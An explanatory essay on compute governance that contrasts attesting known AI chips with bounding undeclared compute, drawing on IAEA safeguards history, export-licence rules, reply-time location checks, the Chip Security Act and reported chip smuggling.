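# Which compute governance regimes need an upper bound on cluster size

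## Proving what known chips do, and proving that no others exist

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. This approach is appealing because hardware is physical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: big training runs need buildings and a great deal of power, a government can deny advanced chips to a buyer, and anyone can count arithmetic operations. Some such rules are already law. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. Others are still proposals, including treaties that would limit a data centre's computing capacity.

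The verifier, who checks compliance with such a rule, may need one of two kinds of assurance. A positive proof is evidence that a known chip, site or training run has a stated property. An upper bound is assurance that a total, including anything unreported, does not exceed a stated amount. Positive proofs are mostly an engineering problem, but an upper bound also depends on how well the verifier can find what owners may be hiding.

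An AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models, such as the Nvidia H100. A cluster is a set of AI chips on one network, working on one task. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each with the capacity of one H100, or about 10^15 operations a second. A thousand H100s at full speed therefore perform 10^18 operations a second and would reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in 10^7 seconds, about 116 days. Real training runs take longer because their chips run well below full speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100-equivalents with a facility that draws about 10 megawatts.

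Attestation, the last term, is a signed statement by a chip or device about its identity, state or activity, which an outsider can check. Usually, the verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs that number and measurements of its own software with a secret key that never leaves the hardware, and the verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's keys. Nvidia's data-centre chips can already do much of this. According to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), they carry an identity fused into the hardware and sign measurements of their firmware and configuration. The paper also notes that the verifier has to trust Nvidia's keys, and that the signature doesn't include the machine's location, so checking location requires an additional mechanism.

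### Two claims about Malaysia

"This chip is in Malaysia" and "nobody in Malaysia runs more than 10,000 chips" are both claims about chips and places, and a legislator could easily put them in the same paragraph of a bill.

A verifier checking the claim "this chip is in Malaysia" knows which chip to query. A satisfactory reply settles the claim as far as the verifier trusts the hardware and the location check, and the verifier can tell if the chip doesn't reply.

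Suppose a verifier wants to check the claim that nobody in Malaysia runs more than 10,000 chips. Every chip that its owner has enrolled signs an honest statement of its location and operator, and the largest operator has 6,000 enrolled chips. If the enrolled chips are the only ones in the country, the claim is true. But if that operator also has 5,000 unenrolled chips in a warehouse, its total is 11,000 and the claim is false. The enrolled chips sign the same statements in both cases, so a verifier who has only those statements cannot tell the two cases apart, even with better cryptography or more frequent replies.

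The same argument fits in one line of algebra. Let D be the capacity that an operator has declared and proved by attestation, U its undeclared compute, and C the limit. The operator complies if D + U ≤ C. Attestation establishes D and puts no ceiling on U. The verifier therefore needs a further quantity, the residual R: the largest amount of undeclared compute that the available evidence cannot rule out. Compliance is established only when D + R ≤ C. In the example D is 6,000 and C is 10,000, so R must be 4,000 or less. (A breach is easier to establish than compliance. If one operator's enrolled chips number 10,001, the verifier needs no other evidence.)

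A closed list can supply a figure for R. It records every item the rule covers, so a missing answer shows up as a gap. Suppose customs officers had a flawless record of every AI chip in Malaysia. If it listed 9,000 chips, the claim would follow without any attestations. If it listed 30,000 and owners had enrolled 26,000, the residual would be 4,000. The claim would still hold, but only just, because even if the largest operator owned all 4,000, it would have exactly 10,000 chips. Attestation reduces the number of chips left to explain, but the ceiling comes from the customs record.

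Making enrolment compulsory would let the state penalise the owner of a warehouse of unenrolled chips, but someone would still have to find the warehouse. A more serious option is to build each chip with a lock that stops it working unless its owner keeps renewing a licence. Unlicensed chips would then be useless, and the register of licences would be close to a complete list of working chips. This could work in principle, but only if every usable chip has the lock. Signed statements from chips with the lock cannot prove that there are no usable chips without it. That requires knowing what manufacturers have made and sold, including before the lock existed.

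Sensors on known clusters can reveal a little about chips elsewhere. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes add-on power meters and bandwidth monitors that could attest to their own readings. A bandwidth monitor might well expose traffic between a known cluster and unlisted chips, but it would not detect a second cluster with no connection to the known one. The Board's brief also lists the total number of AI chips in use alongside the location of AI capacity as things that could be verified. Verifying a particular chip's location requires positive proof, while verifying a total requires an upper bound, so a reader who treats the two as similar tasks could badly misjudge how hard the total is to verify.

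Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements by purpose: stopping violations at monitored facilities, bringing new chips under monitoring, or finding hidden capacity. They found that the proposals focus more on monitored facilities. They also argue that finding hidden capacity is the first of these tasks to become intractable as the compute needed for a violation falls.

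### Correct and complete declarations

Nuclear inspectors faced the same difficulty a generation ago. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. They declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the declaration. A declaration is correct if the material it lists is present in the stated amounts, and complete if it includes everything the state had a duty to report.

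For about two decades, inspectors mainly checked that states' declarations were correct. Pierre Goldschmidt, then the agency's head of safeguards, compared their method to financial accounting in the IAEA Bulletin (1999). Plant operators keep ledgers of nuclear material, the state reports the balances, and inspectors audit the books, measure the material, and monitor it between visits with seals and cameras. Goldschmidt wrote that inspectors using this method tacitly assumed the state had reported everything. On routine inspections they could go only to agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities, so they could not easily detect activity that used no declared material.

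The weakness lay more in inspectors' information and access than in the law. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains that a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard type under the treaty, covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. Inspectors were therefore responsible for the whole country but could enter only a few places in it.

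Iraq showed the gap between inspecting known facilities and proving that no others exist. For years, IAEA inspectors had visited Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, where they saw three or four buildings: two reactors, a small store and a laboratory-scale fabrication plant. When inspectors returned in 1991, after the Gulf War, their leader, Dimitri Perricos, found "a whole, new area of Tuwaitha where safeguards inspectors had never been before", according to remarks quoted by the Washington Institute. Iraq had done most of its clandestine development work there. In an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, a member of the 1991 team recalled that earlier inspectors had seen only two or three facilities on the site, under heavy escort. According to the IAEA's history of the episode, what little information existed at first, apart from press speculation,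 was held by national governments rather than the agency. The inspectors received edited versions of it, which they used to look for a suspected centrifuge programme for enriching uranium.

Even if inspectors had found all of Iraq's declared nuclear material in place at Tuwaitha, they would have been wrong to conclude that Iraq had no weapons programme. The IAEA responded with Programme 93+2, which it began in 1993. It describes one aim of the programme as finding a technical and legal basis for inspectors to address whether declarations were complete, while continuing to check that they were correct. In May 1997 the agency's board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, which a state adopts on top of its existing agreement. Under the protocol, the state reports on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research and the manufacture and export of sensitive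 equipment. It also gives inspectors short-notice access to all buildings on a nuclear site and lets them take environmental samples in more places.

Inspectors look for secret plants indirectly, by checking whether the evidence about a state's nuclear programme is consistent with what the state has declared. As Goldschmidt explained, a nuclear programme requires particular equipment and infrastructure, uses material in predictable ways and leaves traces in the environment. With enough information about all of these, inspectors should be able to detect a hidden branch of the programme from inconsistencies with the declaration.

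The agency still reports its two kinds of finding separately. Its "broader conclusion", first drawn for a state in 1999, is that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. By the IAEA's count, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force in 2024. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them, and for 61 it could conclude only that declared material had remained in peaceful use. The EU (2026) noted similar figures for 2025 in a statement to the agency's board, with 75 states receiving the broader conclusion and 63 still being evaluated. More than 25 years after the reform, the agency can vouch for completeness in little more than half of the states that have accepted its strongest instruments.

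Even the broader conclusion does not prove that nothing is hidden. The agency draws it when a comprehensive evaluation has found no indication of undeclared material or activities, and the glossary accepts that absolute assurance is not possible. How much assurance the conclusion gives depends on how likely the evaluation was to detect undeclared material or activities if they existed. The record is reassuring but based on few cases. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure of the system with Additional Protocols, whereas the older system had repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. But there were at most a few known attempts at serious violation across all the strongest nuclear verification systems that Baker reviewed. Undeclared chips are also harder to detect than undeclared nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are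 rare and emit radiation, while a crate of AI chips emits nothing, and a chip in operation gives off heat like any other electrical load.

Item-specific safeguards agreements, an older nuclear arrangement than the Additional Protocol, do not require proof that a state has no undeclared material or facilities. Under such an agreement, a state accepts inspection of particular material, equipment or facilities, typically because a supplier made that a condition of delivery. Inspectors look for diversion of those items and misuse of those facilities. They have no objective that concerns the state as a whole, so the state could run a second programme elsewhere without breaching that agreement. This is enough for a supplier who wants only to be sure that its own reactor is used peacefully, and many possible rules about chips would likewise concern only particular chips.

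### Four subgoals for AI compute

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, took the IAEA's pair of correct and complete as their starting point and reworked it for chips. In their setting a Prover (a company or a government) declares which large clusters it owns and what it used them for, and a Verifier tests the declaration. They confine themselves to large-scale activity, by which they mean the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. The Verifier has four subgoals:

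- 1.A: the declared uses are accurate. The Prover really did train the model, or generate the outputs, in the way it claims.
- 1.B: the declared uses have the properties that the rule requires. A developer might declare its training data quite honestly, and the data might include biological sequences that the rule forbids.
- 2.A: the declarations account for all large-scale use of the clusters that the Verifier knows about.
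- 2.B: no undeclared large-scale clusters exist that someone could use for a violation, whether on sites of their own, inside known data centres, or as a scattered collection of chips under one owner's control.

Correctness in the nuclear sense corresponds to 1.A, and completeness to 2.A and 2.B together. Dividing completeness in two is the most useful part of the framework because 2.B is so much harder than 2.A. For 2.A, the verifier knows which chips exist and can calculate the maximum chip-hours available. A hall of 10,000 chips offers 240,000 chip-hours a day, so if the declared jobs add up to 200,000, the other 40,000 need an explanation. One possible explanation is that chips were idle, which instruments can test. For example, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the electric current drawn by a GPU (a graphics processor, the most common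 kind of AI chip) to flag at least 99.9 per cent of the recorded intervals of forbidden training. For 2.B, the verifier has no known chips to attach sensors to, and must first find the chips or else show indirectly that they cannot exist.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) makes nearly the same distinction, between unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs in data centres that the verifier knows about. The version by Baker and colleagues has the advantage of also covering a hidden cluster inside a known data centre, which falls between those two cases. Tuwaitha was a case of this kind, because inspectors knew the site well but had never seen the part they needed to see.

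Baker and colleagues conclude from the framework that a regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest subgoal, because a Prover who wants to cheat will do so wherever detection is least likely. If a verifier would catch 95 per cent of false declarations and 95 per cent of undeclared jobs on known chips, but only 20 per cent of hidden clusters, the regime would catch about 20 per cent of competent cheats. Spending more on verifying the known chips would not raise that figure. A Prover could also reach a forbidden total by combining undeclared work on known chips with a hidden cluster, each too small to count as large-scale. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this by setting the threshold for each subgoal at, say, half the amount that the rule is meant to control.

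The weakest-link argument applies only to the subgoals that a rule needs, and Baker and colleagues point out that narrower rules need fewer of them. A rule that requires somebody to do something, such as serving customers the advertised model rather than a cheaper one, needs only 1.A and no search for hidden chips. A compute cap, which limits how much computing capacity a company, country or group may hold, needs a declaration of ownership and then only 2.B, the search for hidden chips, because it doesn't matter what the chips are doing.

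### A test for any rule

Rules rarely arrive with their subgoals attached, and 2.B as Baker and colleagues define it is a single question about large clusters anywhere. Many rules concern smaller quantities or a much smaller territory. Four steps are enough to place them:

1. Write the violation as one sentence.
2. Ask whether a chip unknown to the verifier could make that sentence true.
3. If it could, name the population that must be complete: a shipment, a building, a company, a country or the world.
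4. Ask who already holds a closed list of that population.

The first step is to state the violation, because the text of a rule tends to obscure how far it reaches. No one could state in a sentence what would violate "Operators shall ensure responsible use of advanced computing", so no amount of evidence could verify compliance with it. The subject of the sentence needs particular care because it determines whether the verifier has to examine one company ("Acme trained a model without a licence") or all of them ("someone trained a model without a licence").

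If the answer at the second step is no, subgoal 2.B drops out and positive proofs will do. The verifier may still have plenty of work with known chips and their hours, but it is work with a definite end. If the answer is yes, the rule needs an upper bound, and the third step settles how far the bound must extend. The five populations form a ladder:

| Population that must be complete | Who may hold a closed list | How a chip can be missing from it |
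|---|---|---|
| A shipment | The exporter, in the licence and packing list | Extra chips travel in the same crate |
| A building | The operator, in its inventory; an inspector can recount | A rack stands in a room that nobody opened |
| A company | The company, in its asset register and cloud bills | A subsidiary or shell company owns or rents it |
| A country | Usually nobody; customs records come closest | Smugglers brought it in, or it arrived before the records began |
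| The world | Chipmakers and their main suppliers, for numbers made | A factory ran an unrecorded batch |

Advanced chips may be easier to count worldwide than within one country, because so few firms make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Most national borders have no comparable bottleneck. But a production count does not show who has the chips or where they are. To work out how many chips one country could be hiding, a verifier would have to subtract every chip accounted for elsewhere from the world total, and any errors in those counts would carry over into the result.

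The company rung is also deceptive because cloud providers' billing records, even if each provider's are perfect, do not give a complete list of one customer's compute. These providers rent out computing by the hour and already keep detailed records of which customer used which chips and for how long. Ansari rates the records as usable for monitoring now, but limited mainly by incompleteness, because each provider sees only its own customers, nobody combines the records across providers, and they leave out chips that a company runs on its own premises.

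Two further questions matter at the fourth step. The first is whether the holder of the list has a reason to falsify it. A company's asset register is a good closed list for catching clerical errors but a poor one for catching deception by the company, which wrote both the register and the declaration. Records kept by a supplier or a customs office are better evidence because the company doesn't write them. The second question is from what date the list is closed. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if every new chip goes onto a register as it leaves the factory, the search for hidden capacity is needed only once, when the agreement begins. Chips sold before that date remain a problem until somebody finds them or they become too old to matter.

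Two invented rules illustrate the test. In the first, a health ministry lends a hospital fifty AI chips on condition that they stay in the hospital's basement and run only medical imaging. The violation is "One of the fifty chips left the basement or ran something other than medical imaging." An unknown chip cannot make that sentence true, because the loan agreement lists all fifty by serial number, so the test stops at the second step. The ministry needs a location check on fifty chips and an account of at most 1,200 chip-hours a day, and if a chip fails to reply, the ministry knows which one to inspect. The test also shows that the hospital could buy sixty more chips and train a chatbot on them without breaking the rule, which the ministry may not have intended. If the ministry objects to that, it needs a different rule, with a different violation and a different answer at the second step.

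The second rule is that no company may operate more than 2,000 AI chips in the country. Chips unknown to the regulator could put a company over this limit. The regulator has to consider all AI chips in the country, not just those of a particular company, because the offender could be a firm it has never heard of. Probably nobody has a complete list of those chips. Suppose the largest declared operator has declared 1,600 chips, all of which attest faithfully. The regulator still has to show that this operator has no more than 400 undeclared chips. If the operator buys and declares another 390, the regulator's task becomes harder, because it must now show that the operator has no more than 10 undeclared chips.

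Small changes to this rule's wording change the population of chips that inspectors must account for. If the rule applied to one named company, the population would be that company's chips, including any that it rents or holds through subsidiaries. If it set a limit of 2,000 chips for each building, the population would again be every chip in the country, because the breach could occur in a building that no inspector has visited. An inspector with a floor plan and a key to every room could count the population in person only if the rule named the building.

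## Export and location rules

An export licence covers particular chips. Before a controlled shipment leaves the United States, the exporter tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issues licences, the number and model of the chips and who will receive them. BIS may approve the sale on conditions, for example that the chips stay at the customer's data centre. Only chips in the shipment can violate that condition, so BIS needs only a complete list of them and proof that each one is still there. The seller already has such a list, because it bills by the unit and keeps serial numbers for warranty claims.

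A dishonest seller could leave chips off the list. To catch that, BIS would have to compare the invoice with payments, customs papers and the buyer's receipts. This is ordinary auditing, and since all the papers concern one shipment, an auditor can check them all.

### Locating a chip by its reply time

The seller's list gives the number of chips but not their location once they have left, and smugglers exploit this. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on to China and then disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips, or 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

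Satellite positioning is little help, because its signals don't get through data-centre walls and a cheat can easily fake them. The leading alternative is to time an ordinary attestation:

1. A landmark server, meaning a trusted computer at a known address, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip returns the signed number, and the server stops the clock.
3. The server halves the elapsed time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The chip cannot be farther away than that.

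Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from a server to a chip and back, it spent at most 5 milliseconds on the way out, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. A circle of that radius around a server in Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta but not southern China, which is roughly 2,000 km away at its nearest point.

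The true distance is normally shorter than the calculated one, because cables bend and both routers and chips take time to respond. A cheater can make a chip look farther away by adding delay, but making it look nearer is much harder. If an accomplice in Singapore forwards the random number to a chip in Shenzhen, the extra journey increases the measured time, and the accomplice cannot answer alone without the chip's key. The two remaining ways to cheat are to extract the key and use a copy of it near the landmark, or to use a faster link than the verifier assumed. Radio travels through air at nearly 300 km a millisecond, so a cautious verifier would treat a 10-millisecond reply as proof that the chip is within 1,500 km, rather than within 1,000 km.

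The required reply time depends on which locations the verifier wants to rule out. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark server there would have to receive a reply within 1.4 milliseconds, the round-trip time at fibre speed, to show that a chip had not crossed the border. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of location checks, gives about 50 miles. Fifty miles is 80 km, or a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds, so the landmarks have to be close to the data centres.

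The servers required are affordable. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on H100s needed only servers that Google already rents out.

### Sixty chips that do not answer

Suppose BIS licenses the sale of 10,000 chips to a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. At the first check, 9,940 of them respond quickly enough to show that they are within 50 miles of the site. The other 60 don't respond. BIS then knows that the buyer could have diverted at most 60 chips, without searching for any other chips in Malaysia.

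At most 60 chips were diverted, assuming that the list includes every chip sold under the licence, nobody has copied a key, and the reply times are genuine. The true number may well be zero, because a chip might not reply for many innocent reasons. It may have failed and possibly been returned to the manufacturer under warranty. The operator may be keeping it as a spare, or may have switched off a hall for repairs. A firewall may be blocking the landmark server, or somebody may have forgotten to install the software.

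BIS cannot tell these cases from theft by the silence alone, but it can start with the simplest checks. If all 60 chips went quiet on the same afternoon and share a network switch, the switch is the likely cause. Scattered losses over several months look more like ordinary breakdowns, although a patient thief would produce the same pattern. The operator should get a few days to reconnect what it can. After that, BIS can ask the manufacturer about returns and send an inspector to read the serial numbers of the rest. The inspector should insist on seeing dead chips, because an operator that has sold a chip can easily claim to have scrapped it. If 31 chips come back online, the manufacturer has 14 and the inspector finds 12 in a storeroom, the number of possibly diverted chips falls from 60 to 3.

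Follow-up matters more as licences multiply. If BIS let 60 chips in every 10,000 (0.6 per cent) go unaccounted for under each licence, 6,000 of a million exported chips could go missing, even though each licence on its own would look nearly in order.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make checks like these compulsory for advanced chips sold abroad. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group led by Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.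 The mechanism would have to be able to show reliably whether the chip has been diverted to a destination of concern.

Instead of a reply-time check, Commerce could accept periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also lists certification by an American company or its subsidiary that keeps secure control of the chips. All of these can provide positive proofs, but of differing quality. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a cheat could prepare for them. An operator that had lent chips out could bring them back for the day.

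The committee's text deals well with chips that don't respond. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. They would therefore have to report the 60 chips in Johor unless the operator could account for them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's page on the 2025 version describes a weaker duty, under which companies notify the authorities only if they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Under that version, BIS might never have heard of the 60 chips, because a failure to respond is not evidence of either.

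The committee also slowed the bill's timetable. The 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to impose the basic requirement. Commerce now has two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to impose any it finds appropriate, though it may decide to impose none. Rehman calculates that these mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment.

The 2025 text also bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a lock that disables a chip outside a permitted area). The wording that supporters quote leaves manufacturers free to install a kill switch, so it is narrower than the "ban on kill switches" they call it. In either case, the bill would give BIS better evidence of a theft, but a smuggled chip that stops responding would keep working.

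Congress has not yet enacted the bill, though it came close in early December 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to their inclusion on 3 December. He had not signalled support before, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire (2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval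 the package needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. The measures could still be dropped. In 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied to have a similar one removed from the defence bill.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia meanwhile announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, must use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software combines server readings with communication delays to estimate whether chips are at authorised sites, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia gave no date for the requirement to take effect. The requirement does not apply to other buyers, including universities and shell companies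 that pose as ordinary businesses.

### Objections to tracking, and the replies

The chip industry's first public objection to the Act was about feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a physicist and sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia now imposes such software on its own customers, so the objection is much weaker where customers cooperate. However, use by willing customers cannot show how well the software would hold up against an owner with money, time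 and physical possession of the chip.

Some object on security grounds that a channel for checking chips could become a back door that hackers or the American government might use to spy on customers or switch off their chips. Chinese authorities have raised such suspicions about Nvidia's products, and Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches or back doors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that a reply-time check uses attestation features chips already have, that the owner would control the software, and that the check could not read the owner's data or stop the chip. It adds that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report.

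This answer is convincing for the timing check, because the landmark server records which chip replied and how long it took, but nothing about the model the chip is training. The answer is less convincing for a broader tool such as Fleet Intelligence, which also takes readings from the servers. The campaigners themselves note that power readings can reveal a customer's training schedule. Software that reports to an outsider from thousands of machines also gives hackers another target, even if it has no control over the chips. Legislators could require the timing check and leave out the other readings.

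Some sensitive data centres have no internet connection, and trade associations argue that these sites could not comply. The bill's supporters point to audits and certification, which work without a network. This solves the legal problem, but at those sites an inspector's visit has to replace the signed reply, and visits are slower and more expensive.

Some also worry that foreign customers will distrust tracked chips and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Supporters of tracking reply that if Washington cannot check individual chips, it will restrict sales to whole regions. Recent events partly support this. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), citing the risk of diversion, began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. The rule, in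 *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), burdens honest and dishonest buyers in those countries alike, but it also helps verification because each new licence produces a list of chips that BIS can check later.

### Export rules that limit quantity

To check a licence condition about where chips are, a verifier needs only the list of chips under that licence. Some export rules also depend on an amount of computing power, and for those the verifier has to find out whose records contain the total. The American regulations measure chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.

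The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the oldest of these rules, which covers supercomputers, in October 2022 and revisited it a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its goods are for a supercomputer in China or certain other countries. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that performs at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations a second) on 64-bit numbers within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. Reaching that speed takes about 1,500 to 3,000 H100s, depending on which of the chip's 64-bit ratings is used.

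The duty depends on what the exporter knew, so its own orders and emails can show whether it broke the law, but not whether the supercomputer exists. Suppose six sellers each supply 500 chips to a different Chinese company, and the six companies install all 3,000 in one hall. Each seller may have complied, and none would have a record of the supercomputer, so someone would have to count the chips in the hall to confirm that it exists.

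The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to limit how much computing power whole countries could buy. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, its stated aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying destinations that accepted security conditions. It allowed most countries outside a group of close American allies 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A single seller's records could not show whether a country had used up its allowance, because several sellers would be supplying that country. BIS could have added up the licences itself, since every sale that counted towards the cap would have gone through it.

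The rule let a buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using any of its country's allowance. Thirty such buyers could together have imported 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the three-year cap. If one owner controlled all thirty, BIS would have had to discover that from company records, because no individual order would have looked unusual. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

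*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in January 2026, has BIS consider applications to sell the Nvidia H200 and similar or weaker chips to China case by case. Under a limit that is still in force, the combined total processing performance (TPP) of a product exported to China or Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The applicant supplies the figures, and an independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance.

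If one company makes all the sales, its books contain both figures needed to calculate the ratio of Chinese to American sales. If server builders also export the same chip, each company knows only its own sales, and BIS has to combine their applications. Smuggling makes both figures wrong. Suppose a seller's books show 100,000 chips delivered to American customers and 50,000 to China, exactly at the limit. If the American customers smuggled 5,000 of theirs to China, the true figures are 95,000 and 55,000, and the ratio is 58 per cent. The seller's books would record every sale accurately but wouldn't show that the limit had been exceeded. This is less pressing for now because, according to Faisal, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China by December 2026.

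The newest threshold concerns rented computing. Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. The licence requirement also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought its chips for local customers may need a licence if it then takes on a large Chinese customer.

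The data-centre operator's billing records are the natural closed list here. They are better than the chip seller's records because they show who used the chips after delivery, but the operator must still find out who ultimately owns each customer. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones that share work as a single unit. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, it would have 7,000, but apparently no provider would reach the threshold if the company were its only such customer.

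Section 6(c) of the Chip Security Act, as Rehman describes it, would allow but not require Commerce to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. BIS could then add up purchases across sellers, provided that the recorded end users were the real ones. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

Ownership is the weak point of such a register. It could list every chip with the right serial number and address and still leave BIS unsure who owned them, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, suggests. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, cites press reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, that would be 115,000 to 150,000 chips, more than the 100,000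 or so that Nvidia has mentioned for its whole tracking scheme. Kondi found that Megaspeed had a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

### Compliance with licences and China's total compute

BIS intends the conditions on H200 sales to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States, and the remote-access rule to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models. To know whether it had succeeded, Washington would need to rule out that Chinese developers have more than a certain amount of compute. Chips that BIS doesn't know about could put them over that amount, so Washington would need an upper bound on their compute, even though each licence does not require one.

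China's total compute could keep growing even if every licensed buyer complied. People holding chips that were smuggled in before location checks existed have no reason to make them respond now. Chips made in China never come under an American licence, and Transformer mentions reported plans to triple Chinese production of AI chips within a year. Location checks also don't reveal who is renting a chip. A chip in Johor that works for a company in Hangzhou can respond promptly and accurately to every landmark server, because it has never left Johor. BIS wrote the remote-access rule to close that gap.

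The evidence on smuggling shows how far compliance with export rules can diverge from the purpose of those rules. Few people now dispute that smuggling happens, though the size of the trade is much less certain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied in 2025 that there was any evidence of chip diversion, but acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China.

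Kondi searched Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company registers. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 a chip, as part of larger contracts that went through uncredentialed companies. Most of these institutions have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. Kondi also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 a chip, these shipments would amount to some 450 chips, bringing the documented total to about 500.

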